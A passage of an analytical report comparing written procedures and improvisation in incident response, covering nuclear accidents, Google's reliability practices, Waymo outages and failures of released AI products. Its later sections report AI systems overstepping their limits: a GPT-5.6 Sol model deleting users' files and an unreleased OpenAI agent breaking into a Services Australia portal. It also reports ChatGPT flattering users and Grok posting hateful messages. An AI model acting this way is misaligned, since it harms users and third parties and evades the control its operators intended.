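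*Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) describes a more cautious arrangement at Amazon Web Services. When an alert arrived, an agent consulted the runbook and posted an initial assessment, usually within 36 seconds. The engineer on duty then decided what to do. In the second half of the study, another agent compared the initial assessment with what had fixed the problem and proposed changes to the runbook. In principle, this lets a team turn an improvised fix into a written procedure.

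The study covered 232 alerts and customer requests over 17 weeks, but it had no control group. Resolution times varied too much from week to week to show a clear benefit. The runbook grew by almost a quarter during the first eight weeks but did not become more specific by the study's measure. Engineers liked the system and wanted to keep it, but this doesn't show that it improved their responses.

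These trials involved faulty servers, databases and settings, but an AI incident may involve a model that flatters users or gives dangerous advice. An agent investigating the incident might share the fault if it is built on the same model, or fail to recognise it as a fault. A developer could use a different model to investigate, or at least to check the proposed repair, although two models with similar training might make the same mistake.

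### The question that each design answers

| Experiment | Question it can answer | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Arriaga and colleagues: the same teams with and without checklists | Do checklists help trained people carry out known steps? | What do people do when no known treatment fits? |
| Casner, Geven and Williams: known emergencies in expected and unexpected forms | Do trained responses still work when the circumstances change? | Which training would make them more reliable? |
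| The Dutch pilot experiment: predictable or varied practice, then the same surprise | Does varied practice help people deal with a new but related problem? | Does the benefit last, or extend to unrelated problems? |
| Roth and colleagues: emergencies that procedures only partly cover | Do crews need to reason beyond their procedures, and can they? | How much do procedures and training each contribute? |
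| Pei and colleagues, and Gopal and Krishnan: agents with and without written guidance | Does guidance help agents diagnose known types of fault? | Does it help or hinder them with other types? |
| Clark and colleagues: earlier and new kinds of failure | Do agents do worse on new kinds of failure? | Is that because the failures are new or because they are harder? |
| Fu and colleagues: repairs under continued use | Do agents' repairs last and stay within set limits? | Would people, or agents with runbooks, do better? |

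The Dutch pilots and the nuclear crews came closest to inventing a response, though they mostly combined methods and equipment they already knew. None of the experiments gave a team a task like that of Smylie's engineers, who had a fault their procedures didn't cover, a day or so to design something new, and a place to test it.

An AI developer could run a small version of that experiment. It could randomly assign half of a group of teams to practise with predictable drills and the other half with varied ones. It could then plant an unlisted fault, such as the misread laboratory results, in a test replica of its chatbot and ask each team to contain and repair it. Evaluators who didn't know which training each team had received could measure how long each repair took, whether it worked, and whether it caused new harm.

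## Evidence from nuclear plants and internet services

Nuclear plants and internet services have both faced real failures that their procedures didn't cover. These incidents can't isolate the effect of a runbook or a training course, because nobody assigned either at random. But they include conditions that are hard to reproduce in a simulator, such as failed instruments, dangerous radiation and millions of waiting customers.

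### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania shut down automatically after losing its normal supply of feedwater. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure, as it should have, but then stuck open. Cooling water escaped through it while the fuel still needed cooling, because fuel stays hot long after a reactor shuts down. Emergency pumps started automatically and began replacing the lost water.

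The operators judged how much water the system held by the level in the pressurizer, a tank that keeps the pressure steady with a cushion of steam at the top. They had learned in training never to let the tank fill completely, or "go solid", because pressure can swing violently without the cushion. The stuck valve was at the top of the tank, and water surged up towards it, so the level rose while the reactor was running dry. The operators concluded that the system had too much water.

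The operators therefore cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, according to the President's Commission that investigated the accident. Much of the core was out of the water for long periods and suffered severe damage. The commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the flow alone.

The falling pressure and still-hot coolant were evidence of a leak, but the operators didn't realise their mistake for more than four hours. Stein's comparison with Apollo 13 emphasises how people tolerate anxiety, but the operators' training explains at least as much. The commission described them as "conditioned" to watch the pressurizer level. Atomic Insights' *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, a blog post, goes further and argues that they responded to these symptoms exactly as their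 training and bad procedures required.

An improvised procedure ruined an oxygen tank on Apollo 13, whereas operators at Three Mile Island caused the damage with a trained response that overrode a working safety system.

### Procedures based on symptoms

*Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants* (Lochbaum, 2016) explains that before the accident, workers had to diagnose the cause of an emergency to know which procedure steps to follow. Even after a correct diagnosis, the procedure was little help if the equipment it named was broken. The industry responded with symptom-based procedures, in which the steps depend on what the instruments show.

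A simplified example shows how they work. Water boils at a higher temperature under pressure, so operators can tell how close the coolant is to boiling by comparing its temperature with the boiling point at the current pressure. Suppose the pressure has fallen to 1,000 pounds per square inch, at which water boils at about 545°F, and the coolant is at 540°F. The procedure might read as follows, with an illustrative threshold of 30°F.

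1. Subtract the coolant temperature from the boiling point at the current pressure.
2. If the difference is less than 30°F, run the emergency pumps at full flow, whatever the pressurizer level.
3. Reduce the flow only when the difference is above 30°F and the pressure has stopped falling.
4. Look for a leak, starting with the relief valves.

The difference here is 5°F, so the operators keep pumping. They don't need to know whether the water is escaping through a stuck valve or a broken pipe. This approach combines a script with improvisation, because following the script keeps the core covered and gives the operators time to find the cause themselves.

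An AI developer could write similar instructions.

| What responders observe | What they do before they know the cause |
|---|---|
| An agent takes a significant action that nobody requested | Revoke its credentials and save its logs |
| Dangerous answers exceed a set rate | Set the filter to its strictest level, then switch off the topic if the rate stays high |
| Monitoring fails, or contradicts what users report | Limit usage until staff have checked a sample of conversations by hand |

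The third row comes from Three Mile Island, where the operators trusted one reading over several others. An AI developer could make the same mistake by trusting a normal-looking dashboard despite a flood of complaints.

*Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines*, a technical report written after the accident, concluded that symptom-based procedures could work well in theory, but warned that different accidents can share symptoms. For example, a cracked tube in a steam generator also makes the pressure fall, but pumping at full flow then forces more radioactive coolant through the crack. So operators still need to make some diagnosis before they finish. The control-room crews that Roth and colleagues filmed in the years after this change still had to reason beyond their procedures.

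### What staff improvised at Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off nearly all power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, where three reactors had been running. The staff had no written guidance for cooling the reactors safely without power. Guidelines for severe accidents at both Fukushima Daiichi and American plants assumed that some power would remain, according to the US National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014).

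Staff connected car batteries to instruments to get some readings back. The idea was sound, but the instruments weren't necessarily reliable once they had power. Heat had probably damaged some temperature sensors, and pressure changes and seawater had probably affected the water-level gauges. After power returned, the staff still found it hard to tell which readings were valid.

They also used fire engines to pump water into the reactors. Fire engines pump at low pressure, so the staff first had to let steam out of each reactor and vent the containment structure around it. The valves for this normally needed electricity or compressed air. Releasing the steam also uses up some of the water covering the fuel, so the new supply has to be ready almost immediately. The cores of all three reactors melted. The council found that the pumped water hadn't cooled any of the reactors effectively, because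 lowering the pressure and venting were difficult.

The time inequality explains much of this failure. The National Research Council estimates that operators without any power have a few hours at most to restore monitoring and cooling before the core is damaged. In that time, the Fukushima staff had to understand the situation, find equipment, open valves by hand and connect the water. Three reactors were in trouble at once, and the council notes that the units competed for equipment and for the emergency centre's attention. Hydrogen explosions and high radiation later made the work harder. The Fukushima staff had no equivalent of the lunar module, which gave the Apollo engineers days to work.

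The staff also had to understand some obscure features of the plant. Reactor 1 had a cooling system that could run without pumps, but it stopped working after the power failed, apparently because its valves had closed. A failsafe in the control logic affected the system when power was lost. The council wants plants either to explain such interactions properly in their procedures or to redesign the equipment to prevent them.

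In 1981, researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory analysed a long loss of power at an American plant similar to Fukushima and concluded that neither training nor procedures had adequately prepared operators for one. The council agreed that the Fukushima accident "was not a technical surprise". The staff had to improvise largely because the industry hadn't acted on what its own researchers knew.

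### Portable equipment and training for the unexpected

The American nuclear industry responded with a programme called FLEX, short for "diverse and flexible coping strategies". Plants keep portable pumps, generators and other equipment, and regional centres hold more. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered plants to be able to cope indefinitely without their permanent power sources.

FLEX is useful in many kinds of disaster because a backup pump can supply water whatever broke the original one. It also makes improvising faster, since staff don't have to find a pump or work out how to attach it. An AI developer could similarly prepare a separate monitoring system, a simpler substitute model and a tested way to disconnect every tool, without predicting which incident would require them.

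The council identified several gaps in FLEX as it stood in 2014:

- The basic plan for one plant, Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, assumed that its batteries and wiring would survive and that portable generators would only need to recharge the batteries.
- Radiation could keep workers away from the places where they needed to connect the equipment.
- Staff would have to coordinate deliveries from the regional centres while already dealing with the accident.

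The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, called the lack of protection for batteries and wiring a loophole that let operators ignore one of the accident's major lessons. The FLEX rules did require plants to be able to run some cooling equipment and read certain instruments without battery power. The council thought it was too early to judge how well the programme would work.

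The council recommended training staff to develop "ad hoc" responses, which it defined as responses that people devise on the spot without having planned or practised them. Some of the training would cover the technical tasks that Fukushima had made difficult, such as lowering reactor pressure without power and recognising a faulty instrument. The rest would build a general understanding of the plant, including equipment not classed as safety-critical, and give staff practice in reasoning from incomplete or contradictory data, setting priorities and changing roles as events unfolded.

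However, the council described the general training as a supplement to procedures and decision aids, not a replacement. It preferred good decision aids where they existed, because people reason poorly under stress and time pressure. It also wanted software on battery-powered laptops to help staff estimate the state of a reactor when they couldn't trust the instruments. American simulators at the time couldn't represent core damage, so operators could only talk through such accidents at a table.

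These recommendations come from an expert committee's judgement rather than a trial. They are still directly relevant to the choice between runbooks and improvisation, because the committee examined one of the worst failures of written procedures and asked for both better procedures and training for improvisation.

### What Google's playbook figure rests on

Large internet services fail far more often than reactors, so their engineers have more chances to learn. The best-known figure in favour of runbooks comes from Google's *Introduction*, the opening chapter of its book on site reliability engineering (using software engineers to run large services). It reports that writing down best practices in a playbook produces "roughly a 3x improvement" in average repair time, compared with "winging it".

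If that held for the invented medical chatbot, a six-hour repair would take two hours. But the chapter supports the figure only with the words "we have found", without giving the number of incidents, a range or a description of how Google made the comparison. Teams may have written playbooks mainly for common failures, which are easier to fix. The chapter also praises "the practiced on-call engineer armed with a playbook", so some of the gain may have come from practice. The figure is an estimate from a company with a lot of experience, but it is not a sound basis for calculating what another playbook would achieve.

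The same passage says that no playbook can replace smart engineers who can think on the fly. Google also caps operational work at half of its reliability engineers' time, and aims for no more than two incidents per on-call shift so that they can investigate each one properly. These limits help engineers keep the spare capacity and knowledge of the system they need to improvise.

In *Why I Hate Our Playbooks*, Rees (2020) describes how writers who fear missing something add so much detail that their colleagues can't keep the playbook up to date or find what they need in it. Google's *incident management guide* says that playbooks help only if on-call staff know about them. It recommends an exercise called the Wheel of Misfortune, in which engineers role-play an outage. A colleague describes the symptoms, and the person playing the on-call responder explains what they would check and do next.

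### Breaking systems on purpose

Google also creates real failures. Its engineers founded the Disaster Recovery Testing programme, or DiRT, in 2006, according to *Google DiRT*, a chapter in a book on chaos engineering. Chaos engineering means deliberately causing faults in a system to test whether it copes as its designers expect.

*Weathering the Unexpected* (Krishnan, 2012) describes Google's annual company-wide test, which lasted several days and involved hundreds of staff. Organisers broke live systems and kept important experts and managers out of the response. In one test, they simulated an earthquake near the company's California headquarters by shutting down a data centre. Some teams improvised by moving their services onto their own workstations, but these fixes all failed because the organisers had also disconnected the headquarters. The outage also disrupted the login systems and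 locked most teams out of their workstations.

Other tests exposed flaws in Google's written plans. In the first test of an emergency communications plan, only one person found the plan and joined the right conference call. More than 100 found it the next time, and Google discovered that the line could hold only 40. In a simulated power cut, staff needed a large amount of diesel for the generators but didn't know where to find the emergency spending procedure, and one employee offered to put the six-figure cost on a personal credit card.

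The workstation fix and the credit card were both improvised quickly, but only the workstation fix depended on something the disaster had also broken. Before relying on an improvised fix, responders should check which dependencies it shares with the system that failed.

Krishnan acknowledges that the tests caused accidental outages and sometimes cost Google revenue. Organisers required a plan for reversing each test and had experts in a command centre ready to step in. They also exempted services they already knew would fail. Krishnan recommends testing simple backups continuously and saving the big events for complicated failures that involve several teams. The examples show convincingly that drills find hidden faults, but Krishnan doesn't measure whether staff who took part handled later emergencies better.

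### How engineers resolve unfamiliar outages

SNAFUcatchers' *Winter storm STELLA* looks more closely at what people do when no runbook fits. Ohio State University, Etsy, IBM and the stock exchange IEX formed the SNAFUcatchers group. About 20 people met in New York in March 2017, and each company presented an unexpected failure that its engineers had handled.

In one case, a change that engineers made to set up a single test server caused an automatic system to install an incompatible version of Apache, a web server program, on several hundred machines. The new version wouldn't start. The installations were staggered, so the service lost machines gradually while the team asked how many more it could lose and still keep running. Some of the monitoring tools also needed Apache, so the team lost those too. The service survived partly because the updating process was broken on a few machines,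 which left them running the old version.

Another team found that even simple commands on an important server took minutes to run. A program that recorded every command for auditors was waiting for a blocked logging system. The engineers were using those same commands to search for the fault. They considered this cause only late in the response, and stopping one logging program cleared the blockage.

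All three cases surprised the engineers. SNAFUcatchers explain that engineers can't see software directly and must rely on mental models of how it works, which are incomplete and soon go out of date. The engineers first searched broadly for clues, then quickly formed, tested and discarded explanations. They mostly used basic commands and raw logs, even though they had sophisticated automated tools. They also looked for ways to test fixes before applying them, and considered action much riskier when they didn't know the cause.

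John Allspaw's *Trade-Offs Under Pressure* (2015) studied teams resolving internet outages. SNAFUcatchers cite it for two of the same patterns. Engineers often notice that a problem resembles an earlier one and start from there, without comparing every possible option. They also give up less important goals to protect more important ones, for instance by accepting a slower service to keep it running.

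One company had prepared part of its improvised solution. Its engineers decided to move a failing message system to a new server, but their usual tool for such changes had stopped working. They used a backup method they had chosen beforehand, and the move succeeded.

The companies picked their own cases, and in each one responders limited the damage before a full outage. We can therefore learn a good deal from the workshop about how skilled engineers work, but not how often they fail or how much their methods contribute to success. The cases suggest that AI developers should give responders direct access to logs and simple controls, and a way to use both when the normal tools are down.

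### The PHP flaws of October 2026

On October 21, 2026, the makers of PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites, released fixes for two flaws that could let attackers take over servers. Whittaker (2026) recounts in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* that researchers had found the underlying bugs in 2024. Nobody fixed them then because nobody knew how to exploit them. In 2026 a team at the security company Calif used AI to work out how. The PHP Foundation spent months getting fixes to the largest web hosts before announcing them publicly.

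After the announcement, many other organisations had to try to install the fix before they were attacked. They could contain the danger by going offline. In France, ministries, the tax portal and the weather service displayed maintenance pages at the request of the national cybersecurity agency, according to Yaktu's *Deux failles de PHP entraînent la mise hors ligne de nombreux sites* (2026). EconoTimes' *PHP Patches Two Critical Flaws Found Through AI-Assisted Research* (2026) reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, took supporting services offline until it could patch them safely.

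There were fewer break-ins than expected. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts within a day, but that German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none had succeeded. Whittaker credits the early distribution of fixes and the difficulty of exploiting the flaws. However, Amazon found some attacks from before the announcement, and many servers remained unpatched at the end of October.

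By December, Irei was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) whether the security world had overreacted. The absence of mass break-ins doesn't settle the question, because the shutdowns may have prevented some and the organisations had to decide before they knew how hard the attack was. SNAFUcatchers had noted that people readily criticise such sacrifices afterwards, especially when they work, since the disaster that would have justified them never happens. An AI developer that withdraws a model for a day should expect the same criticism, but it can at least record what staff knew at the time and what losses the shutdown caused.

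Wikimedia announced another drill the morning after the emergency (*Wikis read-only*, 2026). It planned to move all its wikis from a data centre in Virginia to one in Texas on October 28, to test its tools and procedures. Readers would keep access throughout, but nobody would be able to save edits for a few minutes.

### What AI developers can copy

AI developers can adopt some of these practices with little change. They can write containment steps based on symptoms, hold drills without their best experts, and keep controls that work when the main system is down. They should also revisit dangers they have dismissed. People had warned about a long power failure at a reactor and found the PHP bugs years before either problem caused an emergency. NASA had likewise dismissed the simulated loss of fuel cells before Apollo 13.

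Other practices depend on conditions that AI developers don't have.

| Condition | Nuclear plants | Internet services | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known behaviour | Physics sets many of the danger points | Engineers can trace code, though interactions surprise them | Nobody can fully predict a model's behaviour from its design |
| Stability | Designs last for decades | Software changes constantly | Models, tools and users' habits all change |
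| Noticing failure | Instruments, if they have power | Errors and slow responses are often obvious | Harmful answers can look like normal service |
| Practising on the real system | Too dangerous for serious accidents | Possible with limits and a way to stop | Possible for servers, but not with harmful answers to real users |
| Outside control | A regulator can order every plant to change | Authorities often rely on advice and requests | Newer regulators with less experience of AI incidents |

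Symptom-based procedures in nuclear plants can take their thresholds from known physics, because water at a given pressure boils at the same temperature in every reactor. No comparable law determines how much flattery or bad medical advice from an AI model should trigger a shutdown, so the developer has to choose a threshold from limited evidence and revise it as users and models change.

The nuclear industry can spend years writing procedures and training people on them because plant designs are stable. An AI runbook can be wrong within weeks if a new model responds differently to the same filter. Developers could rerun the runbook's main steps against every new version before release, as they already do with other tests.

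AI products are more like internet services than nuclear plants, since they run on similar servers and developers can restore earlier versions of them. But Google traces roughly 70% of its outages to changes in a live system, where an obvious first response is to reverse the change, and that option did not exist for the misread laboratory results.

Fault injection needs the most adaptation. Google can cut off a data centre for an hour and accept a short outage, but an AI developer shouldn't give dangerous advice to the public to see whether its staff notice. It could instead plant the fault in a test replica, run simulated conversations through the normal monitoring system, and measure how long staff take to notice the fault.

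A developer that hosts its own model does have one advantage over the PHP Foundation, because it can apply a fix once for everyone.

Regulators may be the hardest part of the nuclear system to reproduce. After Three Mile Island, the regulator's licensing division sent a letter with new requirements to every company that was running or building a power reactor or had applied to operate one (Eisenhut, *Supplement 1 to NUREG-0737*). The requirements included upgraded emergency procedures and displays of the most important safety readings. AI has no equivalent set of tested procedures that a regulator could order every developer to adopt, and their products differ enough that one set might not suit them all.

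## Failures of released AI products

AI developers have no standard procedures for handling failures of their products, so they have responded in their own ways. Six incidents from 2025 and 2026 are documented publicly in enough detail to establish roughly who did what and when. One involved ChatGPT, and another involved Grok, xAI's chatbot, which replies to posts on the social network X. Two involved Anthropic's model Claude, which also powers the programming agent Claude Code. The other two involved the driverless taxi company Waymo.

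| Incident | Start | How it came to light | First main action | Final repair | What existed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery in ChatGPT | April 24, 2025 | User feedback and staff checks | Staff edited the system prompt after 3 days | Previous model back after 5 days | Prompt edits and rollback |
| Hateful posts by Grok | July 7, 2025 | xAI saw them the next morning | Replies off after 16 hours | Faulty instructions gone within 5 days | A way to turn off replies |
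| Three faults in Claude | August 5, 2025 | Users complained | First rollback after 28 days | Fixes in place on Anthropic's own services after 42 days | Rollback |
| Waymo cars stalled in a power cut | December 20, 2025 | Requests for remote help surged | Rides suspended 55 minutes after the surge | New handling of dark traffic lights within 6 weeks | Remote help and a way to suspend rides |
| Three faults in Claude Code | March 4, 2026 | Users complained | Old setting back after 34 days | Last faulty change reversed after 47 days | Reversible settings and prompts |
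| Waymo cars in freeway construction zones | May 18, 2026, or earlier | Cars drove into closed areas | Restriction and corrective steps after the May incidents | None by November 18, six months later | A way to keep cars off freeways |

### Where reversing a change was enough

OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o before it understood what had gone wrong in training. It published its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, after users had the old model back and while staff were still testing longer-term fixes.

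OpenAI had also missed a chance to avoid the incident. Before the release, some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no trigger that required it to act on their unease. It also had no release test for flattery, although it had been discussing the risk for some time. The automated tests looked good, a small number of users liked the new version in a trial, and OpenAI went ahead with the release. It later called this the wrong decision and said that it will block future releases over such concerns even when the measurements look good.

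xAI had a fault that was easier to reverse but needed faster action. At about 11 pm on July 7, 2025, an update to its code brought an old set of instructions back into use, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Grok began posting hateful messages, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, xAI says it noticed the posts on the morning of July 8 and started investigating at once. But it turned off Grok's replies only 16 hours after the update, which would be about 3 pm in California. A runbook that put containment before diagnosis might have saved several hours.

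xAI's engineers then experimented with the instructions to find out which lines were responsible. They identified three, one of which told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. In a hateful thread, this led Grok to add to the hate. OpenAI had deleted a similar line about matching the user's tone from ChatGPT's prompt ten weeks earlier. Reversing the July 7 update would presumably have removed all three lines without any experiments, but xAI would not then have known which lines to keep out of future prompts.

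A simple reversal can take weeks if a company is reluctant to make it. On March 4, 2026, Anthropic reduced the amount of reasoning Claude Code did by default, because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says users soon complained that it seemed less intelligent. Anthropic first tried making the setting more visible so that people could change it, but most kept the default. The company restored the old setting on April 7. The cause was fairly obvious, and most of the delay came from deciding that the change had been a mistake.

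Anthropic took only four days to reverse a fault in Claude Code's system prompt. On April 16, it had told Claude Code to write no more than 25 words between uses of its tools and, usually, no more than 100 in a final answer. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm. A broader set of tests then showed a 3% drop on one measure, and Anthropic removed the instruction. The case is a warning about quick prompt edits like the one OpenAI made on a Sunday night, because even a couple of sentences can do damage that weeks of testing miss.

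### Where engineers had to find the cause

The faults in Claude in August 2025 were harder to trace. One began on August 5, when some short requests went to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long ones. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, this affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. On August 29, engineers made a routine change to how they spread work across servers, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. Reversing that change would have reduced the harm but left the original fault in place, so engineers had to correct the routing itself. They began releasing that fix on September 4.

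Another fault occasionally made Claude put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. It came from a faulty server setting that Anthropic introduced on August 25 and rolled back on September 2. Anthropic also added a test for unexpected characters, which should make a repeat easier to catch.

The third fault came from an attempt to fix an older one. Before a language model picks each word, its software discards the unlikely ones. In December 2024, engineers found that some of Anthropic's servers occasionally discarded the most likely word. The chips did some of the arithmetic at one precision and some at another, so different parts of the calculation ranked different words first. Engineers added a workaround.

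In August 2025 engineers released what they believed was a proper fix and removed the workaround. The workaround had also been hiding a separate bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the most likely words. Without it, the method sometimes returned completely wrong results. The bug came and went depending on which operations ran beforehand and whether debugging tools were switched on.

Rolling back the change still contained the fault. Anthropic rolled it back for one model on September 4. It did the same for another on September 12, after users' complaints suggested that the second model had the same fault. It also rolled back Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although engineers had failed to reproduce the bug there. They then switched to an exact but slightly less efficient method of ranking the words.

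The wrong switches in Apollo 13's oxygen tank had stayed hidden in a similar way. In both cases, people changed something without knowing it had kept an older fault harmless. Anthropic could return to the earlier software within days, but the damage to the tank was permanent.

A 2026 bug in Claude Code also took extensive investigation to diagnose. On March 26, Anthropic released a change that was supposed to clear the model's earlier reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour away, but the program cleared it again at every later turn. Claude kept working without its reasons for earlier choices, so users found it forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of tests. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard for staff to reproduce. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on April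 10.

Afterwards, Anthropic gave the faulty code to two of its models. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not. This is weak support for using AI agents to help with diagnosis, because staff already knew which changes contained the bug. During the incident, an agent would also have had to search many harmless changes and might have raised false alarms about them.

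After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and continuous checks on its live systems. About six months later, its tests again failed at first to reproduce the problems users were reporting. The 2025 faults were in the servers that ran the model, while the 2026 faults were in the product built around it. Tests written after an incident may be useless for the next one, even if they are good at catching the same fault again.

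### A safety step that failed at scale

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for an answer. Waymo introduced this confirmation step out of caution early in its deployment, according to its first account of the San Francisco power cut, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The step had worked in smaller outages.

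On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Some traffic lights failed from noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level and the remote staff fell behind. Some cars sat at dark junctions waiting for a reply. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 pm and sped up its efforts to park the cars or bring them back to depots.

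A queue like this can be harmless for years and then grow quickly. Suppose remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute. Waits are short when 15 requests arrive each minute, but when 25 arrive, the queue grows by five a minute. After 55 minutes, 275 cars are waiting, and the next car to request help will wait almost 14 minutes. These numbers are invented because Waymo has declined to disclose how many cars it has for each remote worker.

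Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the commission's definition of needing outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car resumed driving by itself. Waymo adds that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

The remaining stops could still be serious. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires.

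The city also struggled to reach Waymo. City dispatchers called the company's hotline for emergency workers 31 times, and at least one caller spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo told city officials that the surge in requests had slowed the hotline too, so the same surge impaired both the cars and the backup channel. Google's staff had a similar problem when they moved services onto workstations that the simulated earthquake had also cut off.

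Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, said he phoned Waymo's chief executive to get the cars off the road. It is unclear whether this call or Waymo's own monitoring led to the suspension. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The evidence supports him, since each car did what its designers intended. They had planned for one uncertain car, and perhaps for dozens, but not for hundreds needing the same staff at once.

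Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden increases in these requests. It can also mark an area as blacked out so that cars there no longer need to ask for help at dark traffic lights, a company manager explained in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This removes a safety check when the streets are most chaotic, so much depends on how well the cars judge dark junctions by themselves. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions on the day of the power cut, though remote staff presumably approved some of those crossings.

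Waymo could have found the weakness beforehand by simulating a large outage, or by comparing the likely number of requests with the number its staff could answer. It needed a better written procedure and an earlier trigger for suspending rides, so this incident offers little support for improvisation.

### Where a pause did not lead to a repair

Waymo has struggled to keep its cars out of freeway construction zones. After incidents on May 18, 2026, the company took corrective steps and accepted a restriction, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). In June it recalled nearly 3,800 cars and then changed their software (Slashdot, *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely*, 2026). Three cars later drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco, and another had a separate encounter with highway patrol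 vehicles.

On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from freeways, calling the repeated incidents an imminent hazard to public safety. The order covered only California, but Waymo then paused freeway rides in all 15 cities where it operates. That was sensible containment, because the same software could have made the same mistake in Texas or Arizona. The pause gave Waymo time to work on a repair, but the company had already attempted that repair once. Technopolis News reports that the department will keep its restrictions until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action.

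Waymo says nobody was hurt in the freeway incidents. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, also reports the company's finding that, over more than 270 million miles, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That average is impressive, but it is little help in judging a rare situation in which people are working on foot beside traffic.

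A pause also can't undo harm already done. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) describes complaints from three developers in July 2026 that an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had deleted their files or live data. OpenAI said the model sometimes deleted the user's main folder by mistake while trying to set up a temporary one (quoted in Willison, 2026). This happened mostly when users had given the model full access to a computer without the usual protections. OpenAI had already noted in its safety report that the model went beyond users' intentions more often than its predecessor, though still rarely. A corrected version could prevent further deletions, but users would need a backup to recover the files they had lost.

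### The time it took to notice

Detecting the Claude faults took far longer than the rollbacks did. Users began complaining in early August 2025, but Anthropic did not start investigating until late that month because the first complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback.

A fault that affects few answers may barely raise the complaint rate. Suppose, hypothetically, that users complain about 1 in 100 normal answers and 1 in 10 faulty ones. If 0.8% of answers are faulty, the overall complaint rate rises from 1% to about 1.07%, which staff could easily miss. If 16% are faulty, it rises to about 2.4%. Anthropic saw a jump in complaints on August 29 but did not immediately connect it with that day's routine server change.

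Anthropic's privacy rules also slowed the work, because they limit when engineers can read users' conversations, especially ones that nobody has reported. The rules protect people for good reason, but they leave engineers without the raw logs that the SNAFUcatchers engineers relied on. Anthropic has promised tools for investigating complaints that don't weaken privacy. Developers would benefit from building such tools before an incident, since few people will want to negotiate privacy exceptions during one.

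Users can sometimes supply missing evidence from their own records. During the Claude Code problems in 2026, Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 of her session files, which contained more than 234,000 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from studying code before changing it towards making changes straight away. InfoQ (2026) notes that these symptoms closely match Anthropic's later explanation, although Anthropic did not confirm all of her claims.

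The longest delay involved an agent that OpenAI had never released. On June 19, 2026, OpenAI asked the agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved some data that was not public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in parliament:

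- OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, 54 days later, after a review of billions of past agent runs.
- The company emailed Services Australia on September 10, after another 29 days. It said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.
- The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, and nobody at the agency saw it for almost 36 hours.
- Staff confirmed the flaw on September 15. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials heard about it nine days after the email.

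OpenAI could stop its own agent, but only Services Australia could repair the portal. For almost three months, the people who needed to respond did not know that anything had happened. A better runbook or a more inventive team in Canberra could not have shortened that period. An agreed contact at each organisation would have helped in the last few days, as it would have for San Francisco's dispatchers.

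### Which incidents become public

The six incidents in the table are not a representative sample. Anthropic appears twice partly because it published two unusually detailed accounts of its mistakes. Waymo appears twice partly because its cars fail on public streets and California officials can demand explanations. The table can't include faults that companies fixed quietly or never noticed.

Companies choose much of what they disclose, even under questioning. At a hearing in January 2026, Waymo claimed that its figures on stalled cars were confidential, and Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company largely repeated its earlier statement. Waymo released the figures three weeks later, but in March it still would not tell city supervisors how long the disabled cars had blocked traffic. Outside accounts can also be wrong. SFCTA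 wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, apparently confusing the number of stops with the number of cars.

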